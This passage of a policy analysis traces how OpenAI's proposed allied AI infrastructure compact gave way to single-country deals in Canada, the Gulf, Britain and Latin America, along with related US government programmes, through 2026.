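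Maginative published the most detailed criticism of the Economic Blueprint. It praised the document as lobbying but objected that OpenAI asked for a great deal and promised little in return. It suggested an enforceable "Promise to America", with targets for jobs, a share of revenue for the public and binding commitments on safety. The same objection applies to the compact, because OpenAI made no commitments of its own to partner countries. Maginative also wrote, less accurately, that the Blueprint endorsed the Biden administration's new export controls. OpenAI took the narrower position of supporting limits on sending frontier models to adversaries.

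OpenAI did little to draw attention to the compact. Its announcement of the Economic Blueprint (OpenAI, 2025) mentioned the race with China, the $175 billion waiting to be invested and allies around the world, but not the compact that was supposed to bring them together. Its summary of the March filing (OpenAI, 2025) highlighted changes to the diffusion rule and also left out the compact.

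## Agreements with single countries, May 2025 to late 2026

After the March filing, OpenAI turned to agreements with one country at a time. On 7 May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries as part of Stargate, which it had announced in January with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI (2025) said many governments had asked for Stargates of their own. It offered to help them build data centres inside their borders, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and use both local money and its own to start a national fund for new AI companies. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase and said it would coordinate them with the US government.

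OpenAI clarified the terms in a paper on security published later that month. Partners would invest in Stargate "here in the U.S.", and one of OpenAI's three guiding principles was to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. It was already talking to the officials in charge of export controls. Nobody would gain access to its models without its direct approval, and it would assess the risks of each new model before deployment, because some might be unsuitable for certain places. A government could therefore host and help pay for a data centre without deciding who may examine the models inside or whether the newest ones run there.

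This is a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which every partner has an agreement with OpenAI but none with the other partners. Under a compact, Canada would have eased access for Brazil and Mexico as well as for the United States. Separate deals are quicker because they don't need thirty-five governments to agree, and OpenAI can fit each one to what a country wants. But each government negotiates alone with a company that knows what all the others have accepted. OpenAI can also sign a contract for a data centre, but it cannot waive a visa requirement, lift a tariff or exempt an investor from screening, and these were the obstacles the compact was supposed to remove.

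In November 2024 OpenAI had wanted to start the compact in the Western Hemisphere and perhaps extend it to the Gulf later. The new programme started in the Gulf instead, with the UAE as its first partner, as OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

The deals have not always lasted. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026 and said it would go ahead when regulation and energy costs allowed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land*). The project was to start with 8,000 Nvidia chips and grow to 31,000. Industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States. The compact, which left out energy, would not have prevented the pause.

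### The compact disappears from OpenAI's papers

OpenAI's main policy papers of June, September and October 2025 do not mention the compact. The June paper, *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), is mostly about the United States and Europe, and refers governments that want AI infrastructure to OpenAI for Countries. To attract foreign money, it proposes an "American AI Leadership Reserve", which the United States could create without asking any other government. The reserve would secure compute under long-term contracts, which OpenAI expected to reassure foreign investors with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on American projects.

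The closest proposal to a successor to the compact came in September, when *Electrons Are Destiny* backed a "Strategic Infrastructure Alliance with like-minded nations" to promote American exports of chips, AI systems and energy technology. Members would adopt common standards for data security and privacy, and American lenders such as the Export-Import Bank would finance projects jointly with allied development banks. This plan was more detailed than the compact. However, OpenAI wanted to run the alliance through OpenAI for Countries, and in the next sentence it referred to "these alliances" in the plural, so it may have meant a series of separate deals rather than a single alliance.

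In the same paper, under the heading "US First-In-Line", OpenAI also asked Washington to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government give chosen orders priority, to secure gas turbines, transformers and other scarce equipment for American AI infrastructure. Transformers already had waiting times of several years worldwide. Giving American data centres priority would make buyers in allied countries wait longer, such as a Canadian utility ordering from the same factory.

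By October, OpenAI's proposals barely mentioned allies. In a letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025) linked to the November 2024 blueprint but used only its domestic themes. He wanted the United States to add 100 gigawatts of energy capacity a year, about twice what it had added in 2024. He also warned that a handful of foreign suppliers dominated the supply of materials such as copper and aluminium, and proposed a national stockpile and federal support for American producers. He did not suggest an agreement with Canada, although one would have suited his purpose. Canada is the largest foreign supplier of aluminium to the United States, and American law already counts Canadian companies as domestic sources under the part of the Defense Production Act that he wanted to use.

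### Lehane in Toronto

Three weeks before he sent that letter, Lehane was in Toronto for a technology conference and a meeting with Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. In an interview carried by the radio station CKOM, he recalled that his home state of Maine used to sell its trees as lumber and buy them back as expensive furniture. He said Canada risked doing the same with electricity if it only hosted data centres and sent the power abroad. He wanted the country to use its energy and talent to develop its own economy.

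The advice was good, but OpenAI's own programme does not entirely follow it. A data centre in Alberta that mostly serves Americans exports Canadian power in the form of compute, and a partner that invests in Stargate also sends capital abroad. Lehane answered that Canadian companies in forestry, energy, health care and finance should adopt AI so that more of the benefit stays in Canada.

*OpenAI wants to be part of Canada's sovereign AI play* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that OpenAI had by then extended Stargate to Britain and the UAE, promised to be an anchor tenant for new infrastructure in Germany and Norway, and agreed to supply ChatGPT to schools in Estonia and Greece. Lehane said Canada could follow any of these models. An anchor tenant rents a large share of a data centre before it is built, which helps the developer borrow the money to build it. BetaKit's *Stay tuned* (2025) also reported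 that OpenAI might build in Canada or be a developer's first customer.

Dev Saxena, OpenAI's adviser in Ottawa, argued that no country can handle everything from mining metals to running models, so Canada should specialise and find foreign partners for the rest. This is close to the reasoning behind the compact. Neither he nor Lehane is reported to have mentioned the compact in the three published interviews from that week, even though they were speaking in one of the two countries most likely to join.

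### The sovereign AI objection

In 2025, US tariffs and Trump's talk of annexation gave Canadians reason to be cautious about American partners. Critics doubted that an American company could provide sovereign AI, meaning AI infrastructure and services that a country controls under its own laws. In *Canada Needs Homegrown AI Infrastructure*, published in Maclean's, Joshua van Es, who works in corporate law and founded a data sovereignty initiative, discussed OpenAI's reported talks with Ottawa about data centres. He accepted that a deal could bring jobs, speed and advanced technology, but argued that Canada would get "capacity without sovereignty", because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad.

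The law requires American officials to get a warrant or another legal order to see Canadian files, but not necessarily a Canadian court's approval. Encryption usually protects stored data, but it helps less with AI services because the provider normally has to decrypt a request to answer it. Van Es compared data to the lumber and oil that Canada exports cheaply and buys back as finished products. Lehane had made a similar comparison in his story about Maine, but Van Es used it to argue against OpenAI.

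In March 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author went further in *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, published on Schneier on Security. They objected that OpenAI for Countries works in coordination with the US government, and that putting an American company's servers in Canada does not change whose laws the company must obey. They also described OpenAI's conduct over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence, and some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company did not do so until after the shooting. Before it told the police, its representative met the provincial government and did not mention the conversations. The case is more about trust than infrastructure, but it shows that a foreign company can hold information a government needs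 and not share it.

Their alternative was a public Canadian model, like the Apertus model that Swiss universities and a national computing centre released in 2025. They estimated that Apertus was a year or two behind the leading commercial models and thought that was good enough for most uses. A model that far behind may be enough for summarising documents or answering routine questions about public services. But Canada would probably still have to buy from abroad for software development or scientific research, where the newest models can do far more than those of a year or two earlier.

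OpenAI had already replied to this in Toronto, where Lehane said it wanted to be a "constructive partner" in sovereign AI and would take its lead from the Canadian government. Saxena's point about specialisation implied that Canada could not be fully independent anyway, and Solomon partly agreed, having said that "sovereignty is not solitude". These are arguments against Canada building everything itself, which van Es had not proposed. He would admit foreign providers on conditions, with clauses in government contracts that keep sensitive data under Canadian law. OpenAI's general offer of partnership does not settle whether it could meet such conditions while subject to American orders.

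### Canada's data centre framework

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI joined 22 other companies in signing Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic as well as Canadian companies such as Bell, Telus and Cohere. Hemmadi (2026), in *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*, reported that the principles apply to data centres the companies use as well as those they build, so they would cover OpenAI as a tenant. Companies promise to:

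- create lasting local benefits, which could include jobs, training and access to compute;
- avoid passing electricity costs on to Canadians;
- limit water use and environmental damage;
- be open about local effects such as noise and emissions;
- bring strategic value to Canada, for example through investment or work for Canadian suppliers.

This is better for Canada in one respect than the compact, which promised partner countries no compute. But the principles are voluntary. BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada's new data centre framework* noted that they contain no binding definitions or penalties, and Solomon left tougher rules to the provinces. None of the five principles deals with foreign ownership or American access to data, so they do not answer the sovereignty objection. They respond to the more immediate problem that more than two-thirds of Canadians oppose data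 centres near their homes.

Two weeks later George Osborne, a former British finance minister who has run OpenAI for Countries since December 2025, visited Toronto and Montreal. He said OpenAI was looking at data centre partnerships in Canada because of the country's energy and land. "We haven't made any decisions, but Canada would be an obvious place to look," he told a conference (Nichols, 2026, *OpenAI managing director says Canada an "obvious place" for data centre*). Nearly a year after Lehane's visit, OpenAI was still only considering a project. By contrast, Bell announced in the week of Osborne's visit that it would quadruple the planned capacity of its Saskatchewan data centre, at a cost of roughly C$50 billion.

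### Mexico

OpenAI has announced no data centre in Mexico and no agreement with the Mexican government under OpenAI for Countries. There is no known Mexican response to the compact.

Mexico has attracted plans for data centre investment without the compact. In September 2025 the American company CloudHQ presented a $4.8 billion plan for six data centres in Querétaro at one of President Claudia Sheinbaum's press conferences. The site would supply up to 900 megawatts to computing equipment, according to Mexico News Daily's *CloudHQ announces US $4.8B plan to build 6 data centers in Querétaro*. CloudHQ first announced the project in 2023, before OpenAI proposed the compact. At the press conference, the economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, predicted that data centres and AI would be among the main drivers of the Mexican economy, according to Mexico News Daily's *Data centers, 'one of the main drivers'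 of Mexico's economy*.

Two months later, the Mexican government also announced plans to build its own public supercomputer, Coatlicue, which it says will be the most powerful in Latin America (Associated Press' *Mexico reveals 'Coatlicue,' Latin America's most powerful supercomputer* (2025)).

### Argentina and Chile

OpenAI has done more in South America than in Mexico. In October 2025 it signed a letter of intent with Sur Energy, an energy company, to explore a large data centre in Argentina. Shortly before, Lehane had led a delegation to meet President Javier Milei. OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* presented the plan as potentially the first Stargate project in Latin America. The site would have a capacity of up to 500 megawatts and cost up to $25 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Sur Energy weigh $25 billion Argentina data center project* (2025). That is $50 billion per gigawatt,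 the same rate as Stargate's American target of $500 billion for 10 gigawatts. It is two and a half times the rate OpenAI assumed in its September 2024 study.

The Argentine project is close to what the compact was meant to encourage, but it relies on Argentina's own tax breaks for large investments. Its letter of intent also doesn't commit anyone to build anything.

On 17 November 2026, Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed a memorandum with OpenAI to explore the use of AI in her ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and advise start-ups. The agreement does not cover infrastructure. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the memorandum is not binding and specifies no investment or purchases. The two sides have yet to agree what each will provide. Lincolao called Chile the first Latin American country with such a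 direct collaboration, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao firmó acuerdo con CEO de OpenAI para incorporar IA* (2026).

Critics in Chile raised a concern similar to Canada's, although no data centre was involved. El Mostrador's column *OpenAI en Chile* (2026) argued that there was little danger in simply using OpenAI's tools, but that a government in a hurry to modernise could give one company too much influence over which skills and priorities the state develops.

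### What governments built

The Chilean agreement also has the support of a US government programme. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" exports, meaning packages of chips, servers, AI models, data systems and cloud services. The law firm Steptoe dates the launch of the resulting American AI Exports Program to 21 October. It is now called the American SI Exports Program because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). OpenAI described itself as an "anchor partner" of the programme in its Chilean announcement.

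Under the American AI Exports Program, American companies form consortia and offer AI packages for sale abroad. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) invited the first applications between April and June. The programme's website describes two kinds of consortia. Standing consortia contribute packages to a "menu" that US officials show to foreign buyers, while companies will assemble temporary consortia for particular deals. Consortia that the government selects get priority for federal financing.

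The programme does some of what OpenAI wanted from its Strategic Infrastructure Alliance, including using public lenders, but it is less like a compact because allies take part mainly as customers. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) refers to exporting "to allies around the world". The programme does not make it easier for a Mexican engineer to work in Texas or for a Canadian pension fund to invest there.

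Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is closer in form to OpenAI's proposed compact than the single-country agreements are. Several governments signed a joint declaration on securing the supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. The list was based on trust and industrial strength, much like the "US allies and partner nations" in OpenAI's January 2025 proposal. Canada attended the launch as a guest, but neither it nor Mexico was among the first signatories.

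The USMCA called for a joint review in July 2026. Brookings had seen the review as a chance to cooperate on AI, but it has produced no known agreement on the subject. Relations between Canada and the United States were by then much worse. 鲍's *OpenAI瞄准加拿大数据中心，高管盛赞卡尼计划*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes Osborne making his remarks in Toronto during a trade war. According to the site's other headlines from those weeks, trade talks had collapsed in August and Canadian counter-tariffs took effect in September.

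### OpenAI's international proposals in 2026

OpenAI did return to international cooperation in 2026, but mainly to discuss how governments should manage the risks of AI. In May Lehane suggested a global body that could include China. OpenAI's policy agenda in June did not mention a compact. Altman called for a US-led forum in July, and in September the company called for a coalition on standards. (The National Community Compact of November 2026 concerns American towns and is unrelated.)

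These ideas grew out of the international institutions Altman proposed in July 2024 and the safety coalition in the Economic Blueprint. They do not revive the infrastructure bloc. A bloc helps its members compete by giving them chips, money and supplies on better terms than outsiders get, so admitting China would defeat the purpose. Safety standards, however, become more useful as more developers follow them, and a body that excluded China would have no control over some of the most capable models outside the United States.
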